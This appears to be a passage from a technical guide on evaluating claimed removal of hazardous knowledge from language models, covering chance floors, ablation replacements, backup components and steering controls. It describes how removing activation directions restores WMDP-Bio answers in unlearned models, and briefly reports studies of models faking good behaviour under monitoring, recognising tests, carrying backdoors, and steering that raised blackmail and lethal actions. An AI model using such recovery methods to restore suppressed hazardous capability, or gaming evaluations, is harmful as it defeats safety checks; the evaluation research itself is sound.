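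A model that lacks the knowledge should, by guessing, get half of true/false questions wrong and about three quarters of four-option ones. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) finds higher error rates after unlearning on true/false questions than on multiple-choice ones and interprets this as stronger forgetting. Ignorance does not easily explain this pattern, which fits better with the paper's overall conclusion that current methods mostly suppress knowledge at the surface.

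Untreated models normally show a gap between formats too. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that ordinary chatbots scored lower on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for GPT-4o mini. An evaluator should therefore compare the tested model's gap with the original model's before drawing conclusions from it.

### Reading the explanations

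A small study from August 2026 tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct treated with RMU and a variant called ILU-RMU. Removing a direction from the models' activations raised their letter scores on WMDP-Bio from 28.0% to 53.9% for RMU and from 34.3% to 57.9% for ILU-RMU. The study also classified the text that the models generated for questions on which they had switched to the right answer.

Only 40% of the RMU model's explanations, and 47% of the ILU-RMU model's, supported the answer. The rest contradicted the chosen option, made no sense or gave the right letter without any support. But even on questions that the models had answered correctly all along, only 63% of RMU's explanations and 60% of ILU-RMU's supported the answer, so the lower figures alone don't show that more than half of the recovery was fake. For RMU, contradictory or incoherent explanations made up 37% of each group, so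 they probably come from damage that the model already had.

For RMU, the two groups did differ in the share of right letters with no supporting text, which was 23% among the recovered answers and zero in the comparison group. The samples are small (the percentages all fit groups of 30), so chance could explain part of the difference. The letter score probably overstated the recovery, but by less than the 40% figure alone suggests.

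### Estimating the floor without an ignorant model

When no ignorant model exists, an evaluator can still narrow the floor to a range:

1. Fix the scoring rule first, because a floor for letters doesn't apply to answer text or free answers.
2. Score a few rules that need no knowledge, such as always choosing the longest option. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses one that picks whichever option was most often correct in the training data, and it gets 28.09%. These scores show how much the exam leaks, which is more than a given model will necessarily exploit.
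3. Give the original model the options without the question. It resembles the tested model more closely than a larger one would, although it may still use the hazardous knowledge to guess.
4. Pair each question with the options from a different question, a control that the same medical paper uses. The question is now useless, so a score reliably above chance must come from the options. Unlike the options-only test, this keeps the normal exam format, and the evaluator can run it on the tested model as well.
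5. Separate the guessable questions from the others but report both groups. Then measure options-only accuracy on the remaining questions with a model that played no part in selecting them.
6. Check that the tested model can still take an exam. *Unlearners Can Lie* asks the same WMDP-Bio questions with different labels and layouts and measures whether the answer stays the same. An answer that changes with the labels reflects neither knowledge nor a sensible guess. Scores on unrelated subjects and a sample of free answers help to reveal broader damage.
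7. Calculate the verdict at both ends of the range. For the strong-filter model on the robust questions, a floor of 25% means that the filter removed 47% of the advantage, and a floor of 33.5% means 88%, before any allowance for sampling error.

If the two ends support different verdicts, adding more questions of the same kind won't decide between them, because the uncertainty is about the floor. The evaluator then needs either a scoring rule that leaves less room for guessing or a model that never learned the material.

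## Switching off a component: zero, average, another input's value, or the best constant

An evaluator can also disable the part of the original model that seems to supply the capability and measure what is left, instead of looking for a model that never learned the material. Developers also remove capabilities this way, for instance by clamping the features of a sparse autoencoder. In both cases, some value must replace the component's output because later layers still compute with it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, has no null value that would mean "nothing here". The choice of value matters a lot, since in the GPT-2 measurements below a typical component looks nine times as important under one replacement as under another.

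### Five possible replacements

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP block, which processes each position on its own. Every head and MLP block adds its output to a running total that later layers use. A component can be a head, an MLP block, or something smaller, such as a neuron or a single direction in the activations, which is what steering tests use.

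In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) write A(x) for a component's normal output on input x, and M_A(x, a) for the output of the model M when the value a replaces A(x).

| Ablation | What replaces A(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[A(X')]$, the component's average over the reference data |
| Resample | $A(X')$, its output on another input drawn at random from the reference data |
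| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, its output on an altered copy of the same input |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, L(M_A(X,a), M(X))$, the constant that does the least harm |

D is the reference data, which might be biology questions, ordinary web text or a mixture. The function π changes only the detail under study. In one of Li and Janson's examples, GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John", and the altered copy contains two other names. The loss L measures how far the ablated model's output is from the original's. No formula gives a\* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent, without changing the model's weights.

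### What the model could do without the component

Li and Janson use optimal ablation to measure the best a model could have done on a task without a given component. Here "without" means that the replacement carries no information about the particular input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all meet this condition. Counterfactual ablation does not, because the altered input shares most of its words with the original. Adding random noise to the component's output does not meet it either, because some of the original signal survives.

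Choosing the best constant matters because two replacements that carry no information about the input can still harm performance by different amounts. Both remove the same information, so that loss can't explain the difference. Li and Janson therefore distinguish deletion, the loss of information the component normally supplies, from spoofing, the harm caused by misleading information in the replacement. Misleading information can make the model treat the input as a different one. It can also conflict with what other components supply and produce activations unlike any in training.

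Replacing a component's value with its value from another input can insert wrong information as well as remove the right information. Suppose a classifier has two inputs with different correct answers, always answers correctly with certainty, and relies entirely on one component. If that component's information is removed, a reasonable output is 50% for each answer, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the evaluator instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

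The proof that optimal ablation gives the smallest loss is short. Let g(a) be the average loss when the same constant a replaces the component on every input:

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\, L(M_A(X,a), M(X))$$

Now take any method that chooses its replacement R independently of the input. Zero and mean ablation always choose the same value, while resampling draws a new one each time. Because R is independent of X, the method's loss gap Δ is the average of g over the values that R can take, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

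$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{R}[g(R)] \ \ge\ \min_a g(a) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

The constant a\* carries no more information about the input than R does, so the excess Δ − Δ_opt must come from spoofing. Δ_opt can include some spoofing too, because a component that normally carries strong, exact information may have no neutral value. Gradient descent may not reach the best constant, which would make the measured Δ_opt slightly too large.

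The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement value depends on the input. It could reduce performance less than the best constant does by leaving useful information in place.

### Two worked examples

Suppose the model's output is A plus some other terms, and that A is 4 on half the inputs and 6 on the other half. The loss is the squared difference between the ablated and original outputs. Zeroing A gives errors of 4 and 6, for an average loss of (16 + 36) / 2 = 26. Resampling A from a random input gives the right value half the time, for a loss of 0, and the wrong value the other half, for a loss of 4, so the average loss is 2. Replacing A with its mean, 5, always gives an error of 1, so the average loss is 1, and no other constant gives a lower loss.

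Now suppose the output is A squared, and A is 0 or 4 equally often, so the original output is 0 or 16. Replacing A with its mean, 2, gives an output of 4. The squared errors are 16 and 144, so the average loss is 80. The best constant is √8, about 2.83, because it gives an output of 8, halfway between 0 and 16. Its loss is 64 on every input.

| Replacement | Output is A plus other terms; A is 4 or 6 | Output is A²; A is 0 or 4 |
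|---|---|---|
| Zero | 26 | 128 |
| Resample | 2 | 128 |
| Mean | 1 | 80 |
| Optimal | 1 | 64 |

In the A-plus-other-terms case, 25 of the 26 units of loss from zeroing are spoofing. An evaluator who saw only the total would greatly overestimate how much the model depends on the component's information. The component never takes the value 0 in this case, but a replacement within the normal range can also cause spoofing. In the squared case, 0 is one of the component's two normal values, and zeroing still adds twice as much loss as necessary because it makes half the inputs look like the other half.

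When the output is A plus other terms, the mean does as well as the best constant because the output is linear in A. More generally, Li and Janson state that under squared error, the mean is the best constant if the later computation is linear in the component and the strength of the component's effect doesn't vary with its value. Real networks are mostly nonlinear, so the mean can be a poor choice.

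The one good use of zero is in networks trained with dropout. Dropout sets random parts of the network to zero during training, so later layers learn to treat zero as a missing value. But Li and Janson note that dropout also tends to make a network spread the same computation over many components, which makes a capability harder to locate.

### How much the choice matters in real models

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They disabled the model's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time and measured how much the output probabilities changed.

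| | Zero | Resample | Mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | 11.1% | 17.7% | 33.0% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Rank correlation with the counterfactual gaps | 0.590 | 0.828 | 0.825 | 0.907 | 1 |
| Average gap | 0.0584 | 0.0559 | 0.0405 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |

For the median component, about nine tenths of the loss from zeroing was spoofing. Even when the component was replaced with its mean, the share was two thirds. The rank correlations measure how closely each method's ranking of components by importance matches that of counterfactual ablation, and zeroing matches least. Counterfactual ablation is a reasonable comparison because its inputs match so closely, but it isn't a ground truth. Its gap is close to the optimal one for the median component but more than eight times as large on average, so the two must differ widely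 on some components.

More recent evidence is more favourable to zeroing. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models with two to four billion weights. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a set of components responsible for the behaviour, and measured how much accuracy fell when they set the whole circuit to zero. They then repeated the tests, replacing the zeros with each component's average over altered prompts that had different answers. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they had found the circuit. Their main conclusions held in every case.

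This agreement is reassuring if the claim is that one set of components matters more than another, but less helpful if the claim is that a score has fallen to the floor, because two measurements can rise and fall together while both are too high. Li and Subramani compared zero with the mean, not with the best constant, so spoofing could have inflated both. They also measured accuracy, which misses changes in the probabilities that leave the top answer the same. The agreement was also weaker in places. In two Llama models, the extra damage from switching off one type of neuron circuit, compared with a random set, was noticeably smaller with means than with zeros.

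The effect of the replacement value also depends on whether the test removes the important components or keeps only those. *Through the Looking Glass* first removed the components its method had identified as important, and the results with zero, mean and resample ablation were within seven points of one another. It then kept only those components and replaced everything else. The original prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Zeros did best because many of the other components normally push against the predicted word, and zeroing removed that opposition too, not because of the quality of the circuit. An evaluator who wants to show that a small circuit is enough for a dangerous capability should therefore not rely on zeros.

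### When zeroing looks like removal

Suppose a developer zeroes some attention heads that seem to supply biology knowledge, and the model's WMDP-Bio score falls from 64% to 27%. The heads may have carried the knowledge, or the zeros may have broken later layers that still had the information needed to answer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for studying networks from the inside, warns that zeroing can cause disruptions that don't occur naturally in the model.

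The evaluator can replace the zeros with the best constant. If the score rises to 50%, most of the fall was spoofing, because one constant can't supply the answers to many different questions. The rest of the model can still answer about half the exam, so a report that the knowledge was gone would be a false absence. The evaluator should fit the constant on one group of questions and measure the score on another, because the constant may otherwise reflect quirks of the questions used to fit it, such as one letter being correct more often than the others.

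The 27% score still supports a claim about ordinary use if the developer hosts the model and keeps the heads zeroed. For an open release, the score under the best constant is more relevant, because anyone can replace the zeros. If that score is also low, the developer has better evidence that the capability depended on those heads, though fine-tuning might still restore it.

The damage may also not be specific to biology. Disabling any large part of a network makes it worse at most things, so Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set that has the same number of heads and MLP blocks. In most of their tasks, disabling the circuit did more damage than disabling the random set. On its own, that would suggest that they had found the components for those tasks.

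They then disabled the circuits of the other five tasks. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, disabling a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the other tasks' circuits did. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, which suggests that the circuits consisted largely of general-purpose components. The neuron circuits were more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points under the same method. A random control alone would not reveal such a lack of specificity, so a developer who claims to have disabled a model's biology knowledge should also report the biology score after disabling the components for another task, such as arithmetic.

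### When the average keeps what the inputs share

The result of replacing a component's output with its mean depends on which inputs are averaged. Suppose the output is 9 or 11 equally often on biology questions and 0 on ordinary text, and later layers add it to other terms. Replacing the output with 10, the mean over biology questions, gives a squared error of only 1 on those questions, so the component looks almost unneeded. Replacing it with 0, the mean over ordinary text, gives a mean squared error of (81 + 121) / 2 = 101 on the same questions.

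Both numbers are correct. The loss of 1 measures how much the model depends on variation in the component's output from one biology question to another. The loss of 101 also includes the effect of removing whatever the component supplies on every biology question, which might be a signal that later layers need to handle the subject at all. An evaluator who averages only over dangerous questions leaves that signal in place and may wrongly conclude that the component doesn't contribute to the capability.

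Optimal ablation has the same weakness if the reference data consists only of dangerous questions, because the best constant is then also 10. The theorem guarantees only that the constant carries no information about which biology question the model is answering, so the constant may still carry information about biology in general. It could even supply part of the capability if the component makes the same useful contribution to every answer.

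Only part of the loss of 101 comes from deleting the component's information. A value of 0 normally goes with text that isn't about biology, so inserting it may also make the model treat a biology question as something else. If the reference data is half biology and half ordinary text, the mean is 5, halfway between the two groups' averages, and the loss on biology questions is 26. A mixture seems the best choice for testing whether a component matters to a subject as a whole. The ordinary text should have the same format as the dangerous questions, or the component may appear to matter to the subject when it only responds to multiple-choice exams.

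In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani disabled 256 sparse autoencoder features that had ranked as important on at least half of their name-completion prompts, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they disabled the top features for each prompt separately, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They concluded that the shared features represented the sentence template, while the features that selected the name differed from prompt to prompt. A developer who disabled only the features that recur across dangerous questions could likewise miss the ones that produce the answers.

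A mean can also reveal the input it is supposed to hide. Li and Janson calculated a separate mean for each position in the text, but their prompts had different lengths. At the last position of the longest prompt, only that prompt contributed to the mean, so the mean equaled the original value. They fixed this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. A milder version of the problem occurs when a small reference set includes the question under test, so the evaluator should compute the mean from other questions.

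### When another input supplies the answer

Resampling a component's output from another question on the same exam can insert that question's answer. Suppose a model answers every WMDP-Bio question correctly, one component carries its choice of letter, and the four letters are correct equally often. After resampling, the model gives the letter that was right for the other question. That letter is also right for the current question about a quarter of the time, so the model scores about 25%, the same as blind guessing.

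The probabilities distinguish this model from one with no information about the letter, even though the letter score doesn't. The uninformed model would give each option 25%, for a loss of log 4, or about 1.39, while a model that is nearly certain of a wrong letter has a much larger loss. An evaluator who resamples should report the probability of the right answer as well as the score, and preferably compare both with the result for the best constant.

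Using a replacement value from just one other prompt is also unreliable. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used values from 15 other prompts for each ablation. On average, this brought the disabled layer's direct contribution to about zero, but the results varied a lot between replacement prompts.

The harm from resampling also depends on how closely the prompts resemble each other. Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively little harm on a set of sentences about events that began in one year and ended in a later one, all built from a single template. It did much more harm on the name-completion sentences, which came from several templates. A value taken from the same position in a different template may reflect a different word and different surrounding words, and so may clash with the rest of the network's activity even if the task is the same.

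Counterfactual ablation avoids most of that by keeping the two inputs nearly identical. It works well when one word can change without moving the others, but badly when the change adds a word. For example, adding "not" after "is" in "Paris is a city in the country of" puts a different word in almost every later position. Li and Janson therefore doubt that it can be used on varied, natural text.

Using another input's value keeps the information that the two inputs share. For the earlier WMDP-Bio question about the animal in a study of chronic renal insufficiency, the other input could be a copy that names a different disease. Its activations would still contain the information that the question is about laboratory animals, so the ablated model could still guess rats or mice. That's an advantage if the evaluator wants to know whether a component carries this particular study's result, because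 the model can make that guess without it. It's a disadvantage when testing whether the component supplies biology knowledge in general, since most of that knowledge stays in place.

### Components that take over

Suppose two components can each supply the same fact, but the later one contributes only when the earlier one is inactive. Disabling only the earlier one doesn't change the score, because the later one takes over. Disabling only the later one doesn't change it either, because that component wasn't contributing. An evaluator who tests one component at a time could therefore conclude that neither matters, although disabling both would remove the fact.

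When one component of a model is disabled, others can partly compensate. McGrath and colleagues disabled single attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual prompts, such as which sport a named athlete played. They expected the damage from disabling a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct contribution to the answer, since later layers would lose their input too. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed much more than before, and some MLP blocks that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it less. They named this the Hydra effect, although the model usually recovered only part of what it had lost. The model was trained without dropout, so its training had not required it to work with missing parts.

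Wang and colleagues identified three heads that help GPT-2-small complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, and eight backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Disabling the three main heads lowered it only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Disabling the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

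That interaction is invisible in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on every measurement of that component alone, as long as the main components are working. The evaluator has to disable the main components to tell the two apart. Their method scores each remaining component u by how much its importance grows when the main set S is gone:

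$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of disabling } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of disabling } u \text{ with } S$$

A component that is irrelevant, or that matters equally in both conditions, scores about zero, as it should, because it isn't a backup. The method requires two tests per candidate plus two shared ones, or 284 for the 141 remaining heads in GPT-2-small. Testing every pair of the model's 144 heads would take 10,296 tests, and testing every group of three would take 487,344.

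This score ranks a randomly chosen known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time. The best of the compared scores from the intact model does so 66.5% of the time. Gong and colleagues also disabled 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage to the model. This did not reveal the backups, so the result wasn't just a reaction to damage of that size. The method does need a good starting set, because if the developer has identified the wrong main components, the backups for the right ones may stay hidden.

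*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) proposes treating a part of the network as unimportant for an input only if the output stays the same when that part is disabled, whether fully, partly or together with other unimportant parts. Disabling either a main component or its hidden backup may not change the output, but disabling both does, so they can't both be unimportant under this criterion.

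### Do the backups switch on?

Researchers disagree about how other components compensate for a disabled one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) report in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the compensation to be noisy, probably with no single mechanism. Part of it came from normalisation, which rescales the running total, so removing one contribution makes the others count for more. Another part came from neurons that normally oppose the disabled component.

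Ahmad and colleagues argue that the opposition explains nearly all of it. In their view, some components are counterweights that always push against another component in proportion to its signal. If the signal weakens, the push weakens too, so nothing has to switch on. They studied true-or-false judgments in four models of about seven to nine billion weights. Instead of simply disabling the main neurons, they changed the signal in steps, on a scale they call the dose:

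$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on a true statement and its false counterpart, and Δ is the counterpart's value minus the current statement's. The dose is +1 at the neuron's normal value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the counterpart's value. If a component switches on, its contribution should stay flat until the signal falls below some level and then rise, whereas a counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line. Of the 81 downstream components, 68 had contributions that changed roughly linearly with the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights.

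Zero can also be an extreme value on this scale. In the earlier example where A is 4 or 6, the midpoint is 5. For the input where A is 6, zero has a dose of −5, which is five times as far from neutral as the other input's value. For the input where A is 4, zero has a dose of +5, which exaggerates the original signal instead of removing it. Some of the apparent self-repair after zeroing may therefore be a response to an extreme replacement. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average, but not for every pair of statements.

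Normalisation seems to explain only a small part of the response. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to it. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, the known backups in GPT-2-small kept about 80% of their growth in importance. The straight lines are good evidence for counterweights on this task, but they come from a single type of judgment with a one-word answer. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports signs of two processes in Pythia-410M, another small model. As researchers disabled ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt, one at a time, the response from backup heads grew, while the activity of heads that suppress copied words fell almost to zero.

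Removing the capability also requires removing any backup that has its own route to the fact. A counterweight may not store the fact at all, and disabling it could make the original model more confident in the dangerous answer. To tell them apart, the evaluator can disable the main component and then also the one that responded. If the score drops further, the responding component was helping to produce the answer. If the score holds or rises, that component was probably suppressing the answer less than before.

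Li and Janson acknowledge a related problem with optimal ablation, which is that the best constant may bring out a mechanism the model didn't previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity, but the eight backup heads in GPT-2-small are a reason to doubt that. Although such a mechanism is a distraction when explaining how the model normally works, it is a relevant finding when testing whether a dangerous capability has been removed, because the capability is still there even if the model reaches it by an unusual route.

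### Choosing the replacement and the reference data

| What the evaluator wants to know | Replacement | Reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model as deployed still show the capability? | The value that the developer actually uses | None; test the model as it is |
| How much does the capability depend on what this component says about each question? | Optimal, with the mean as a cheap first check | Dangerous-subject questions, with separate ones for fitting and for measuring |
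| Does the component matter to the subject as a whole? | Optimal or mean | A mixture of dangerous-subject and ordinary questions in the same format |
| Does it carry one particular fact? | Counterfactual | Copies of the question that differ only in the relevant detail and have the same length |
| Is the damage specific to the subject? | The same replacement for random components and for another task's components | The same data for every set |
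| Can other components take over? | The same replacement for the main components, then for the backups as well | The same data throughout, with separate questions for finding backups and for testing them |

If the evaluator can use only one replacement, the mean over a mixed set of inputs is a sensible default. It needs no optimisation, and in GPT-2-small it caused less spoofing than zero or resampling. Fitting the best constant as well is worthwhile before reporting that a capability is gone, because a low score under the mean may still be mostly due to spoofing. The evaluator should refit that constant after adding backup components to the disabled set, since the best value for one component can change when others are disabled.

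## Testing with steering: which control direction to use

Steering changes a model's activations along a single direction, whereas ablation usually replaces a component's whole output. A developer can use steering to suppress a capability, and an evaluator can use it to look for a capability that another method has suppressed. In both cases, the result means little until the evaluator knows what steering along some other direction would have done.

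### Finding a direction and applying it

The usual way of finding a direction, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls difference-in-means, needs two sets of prompts, one with the property of interest and one without it. The evaluator runs the model on both sets, averages the activations at a chosen layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

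$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}} \rVert}$$

Dividing by the length makes v a unit vector. The evaluator can then add the direction to an activation h, or project it out:

$$h' = h + \alpha v \qquad\qquad h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. The product h·v measures how far the activation extends along v. If an activation were (3, 4) and v were (1, 0), adding v with a strength of 2 would give (5, 4), and projecting v out would give (0, 4).

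Adding αv changes every activation by the same amount, |α|. Projecting out v changes each activation h by |h·v|, which can be large for one direction and almost zero for another. Projecting out is also a zero ablation of one direction, so it can give later layers a misleading value if that coordinate is normally far from zero.

### Suppressing a capability or looking for one

Like *Don't Forget It!*, *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* used sparse autoencoder features to suppress knowledge, in this case the answers to some WMDP-Bio questions in two small Gemma models. Setting the features to zero was ineffective, and only scaling them negatively worked. This suggests that much of the drop in accuracy came from spoofing, since removing the features' own signal was not enough.

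In one example of looking for a capability, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When a statement of harmful intent came before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, as if the model lacked the answers. Steering against a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. One feature can't hold the answers to 129 questions, so the model must have had them all along.

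A direction can still favour one answer label over another. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined models that had to say whether one sentence contradicted another. When the models missed a contradiction, they nearly always answered "entailment", so the difference between successes and failures mostly captured a preference for one label. Steering along that difference could change the label without improving the judgment. On a four-option exam with evenly spread correct answers, a model steered to always answer C would score only 25%, but an evaluator should still shuffle the options and check for this preference.

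### The controls and what each rules out

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| No steering (α = 0) | The software or the prompt format changed the score |
| Several random directions of equal size | Any disturbance of that size would have done the same |
| A matched direction, built the same way from unrelated text | Any direction that the model uses for something would have done the same |
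| A sweep of strengths | The result holds only at one convenient strength |
| Unrelated tasks at the same strength | The model became worse, or better, at everything |
| A direction already known to work (a positive control) | The procedure can't change this model at all |

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a no-steering run to measure any drift between the copy of the model it steers and the system that produced the original answers. The paper builds its direction from half of its 100 items and tests it on the other half, which keeps the direction from fitting quirks of the test questions.

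A positive control matters most when steering has no effect. *PRISM* (2026), which tests claims that models fake good behaviour under monitoring, first checked whether its procedure could change a model's compliance with harmful requests. Compliance rose by 30.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B but by only 3.4 points in Qwen3-32B. The paper therefore draws no causal conclusion about Qwen.

Steering can work and still have a weak effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model whose output contains a known marker when it treats a prompt as a test. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that this was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero, while steering vectors reduced it less. An evaluator who tried only vectors would have underestimated how far the behaviour could move. Steering is weaker still when the direction is built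 from inconsistent examples. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering worked better when the individual activation differences agreed more closely with their average. The evaluator can measure that agreement before running any test.

### What random directions do on their own

When the evaluator adds a direction, a fair random control is easy to make, because a random vector of the same length disturbs the model by the same amount. Projecting out a random direction is a much weaker test. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, give a bound on how closely a random unit vector u lines up with a unit concept vector λ when activations have d numbers:

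$$\Pr\big[\,|u \cdot \lambda| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \;\ge\; 1 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B both use d = 4,096. With ε = 0.05, the bound limits the chance of a closer match to about 1.2%. Projecting out a random direction removes, on average, only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so an unchanged score is unsurprising. To match the size of the disturbance, the evaluator could measure the length of the vector that the real projection removes from each activation, then subtract a random vector of the same length instead.

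Dang and colleagues found the same difference when they trained both operations into models' weights, which is unlearning rather than steering at run time. Zephyr-7B started with a WMDP score of 54.4%. Training it to shift its forget-set activations in a random direction lowered the score to 25.6%, and a direction for truthfulness lowered it to 28.2%. Neither direction was related to biology or hacking, so a score near chance is no evidence that a developer has found where the dangerous knowledge is stored. Training the model to remove a random direction only lowered the score to 50.2%, while removing the truthfulness direction lowered it to 32.9%. In a second experiment, though, removing a random direction lowered the score to 37.7% and also lowered the MMLU score by several points.

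Random directions can also change behaviour in ways that look meaningful. *The Pain Axis* (2026) steered models along a direction associated with pain and offered them a button described as bringing relief. The models pressed again more often when the button was a sham than when it was real, by 58 points. Under a random direction, the gap was 52 points. The paper concludes that this behaviour tracked whether steering was on, not relief from pain.

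A single random direction isn't enough to establish the normal range of effects. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* used a vector made from the difference between prompts describing automatic grading and prompts describing human grading. One test put Qwen3.6-27B in staged scenarios where it could cause a death or leak documents. Switching the vector's strength from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of lethal actions from 54% to 88%, while a random vector of equal length raised it only from 66% to 72%. For leaking, the original vector raised the rate from 72% to 88%, while the random one lowered it from 78% to 62%. Both changes in leaking are 16 points, so with only one random vector, it is hard to tell whether the original vector's effect is unusual.

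An evaluator could rank the target direction against 19 random ones. If the target were no different from the others, it would come first of the 20 only 5% of the time. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) in 16 models. Their target direction, built from six general questions, worked no better than random ones, but a direction built from the trigger itself did better.

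### Matched directions

Models seldom use a random direction for anything in particular. A direction for an unrelated concept is a stricter control because later layers may respond to it strongly. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) therefore includes a vector for another task, rescaled to the same length, as well as a random one.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) steered GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a test where it could blackmail someone, to find out whether it behaved well only because it recognised a test. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that a control vector made from two sentences about placing a book on the top or the bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail,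 while steering towards "top shelf" led to none and often made the model say that it was in an evaluation.

If a matched control also moves the score, the target direction may still be meaningful, since both could affect the same mechanism. In PRISM, a direction learned only from refusals steered compliance at least as strongly as the one meant to capture faking. The paper's interpretation is that both moved a general sense of which condition the model was in. Projecting out the supposed faking direction didn't lower compliance under monitoring, but projecting out the refusal direction changed it by 28.6 points.

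When the steering direction is the difference between the original and tested models' activations on biology text, the natural matched control is the same difference on ordinary text, but this control may also carry the biology signal. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text, and that those shifts reveal the subject. If steering with the control also restores the biology score, the evaluator might dismiss a real recovery as a general effect and wrongly report that the capability is gone.

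Comparing the two directions helps, but an estimate from few examples is noisy. In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026), a direction built from five pairs of prompts in the model MiniMax-M2.5 had a cosine similarity of only 0.79 with the one built from all the pairs, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. With 40 pairs, the similarity reached 0.98. An evaluator who uses only a handful of examples could therefore mistake two estimates of the same direction for different directions.

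### Strength and side effects

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. An evaluator who tests only one strength could therefore miss the capability's recovery at another, or credit a direction with an effect that it has only in a narrow range. Since activations differ in size between layers and models, *Selective Disclosure* expresses strength as a share of the activation's length, which makes sweeps of different strengths easier to compare across them.

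The evaluator should score unrelated tasks at every steering strength, not only at the best one. The Pain Axis did this for factual recall in a 32-billion-parameter model, which got 137 of 200 answers right without steering and 138 with either the pain direction or a random one. This result is reassuring about recall but provides little evidence about other abilities. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice exams can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so the evaluator should also check a sample of free text.

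### Removing directions from unlearned models

RMU pushes activations towards a random direction, so Arditi and Chughtai (2024) reasoned in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* that removing this direction might undo much of RMU's effect. They ran the original Zephyr-7B and its RMU version on hazardous prompts and took the difference between the two models' average activations at the last token. This gave them one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, and they projected both out of the RMU model at once.

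The model stopped producing gibberish and recovered about 71% of its lost WMDP-Bio performance and 45% of its lost cybersecurity performance. Some answers were fluent but wrong, so the repair was incomplete. Arditi and Chughtai suspect that RMU also repurposes neurons that the model once used for hazardous subjects, though their first tests were inconclusive.

The August 2026 study whose written explanations were discussed earlier extended this test to six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned with a different method. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio.

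| Method | Unlearned | Best score after removal | Share of the lost score recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% |
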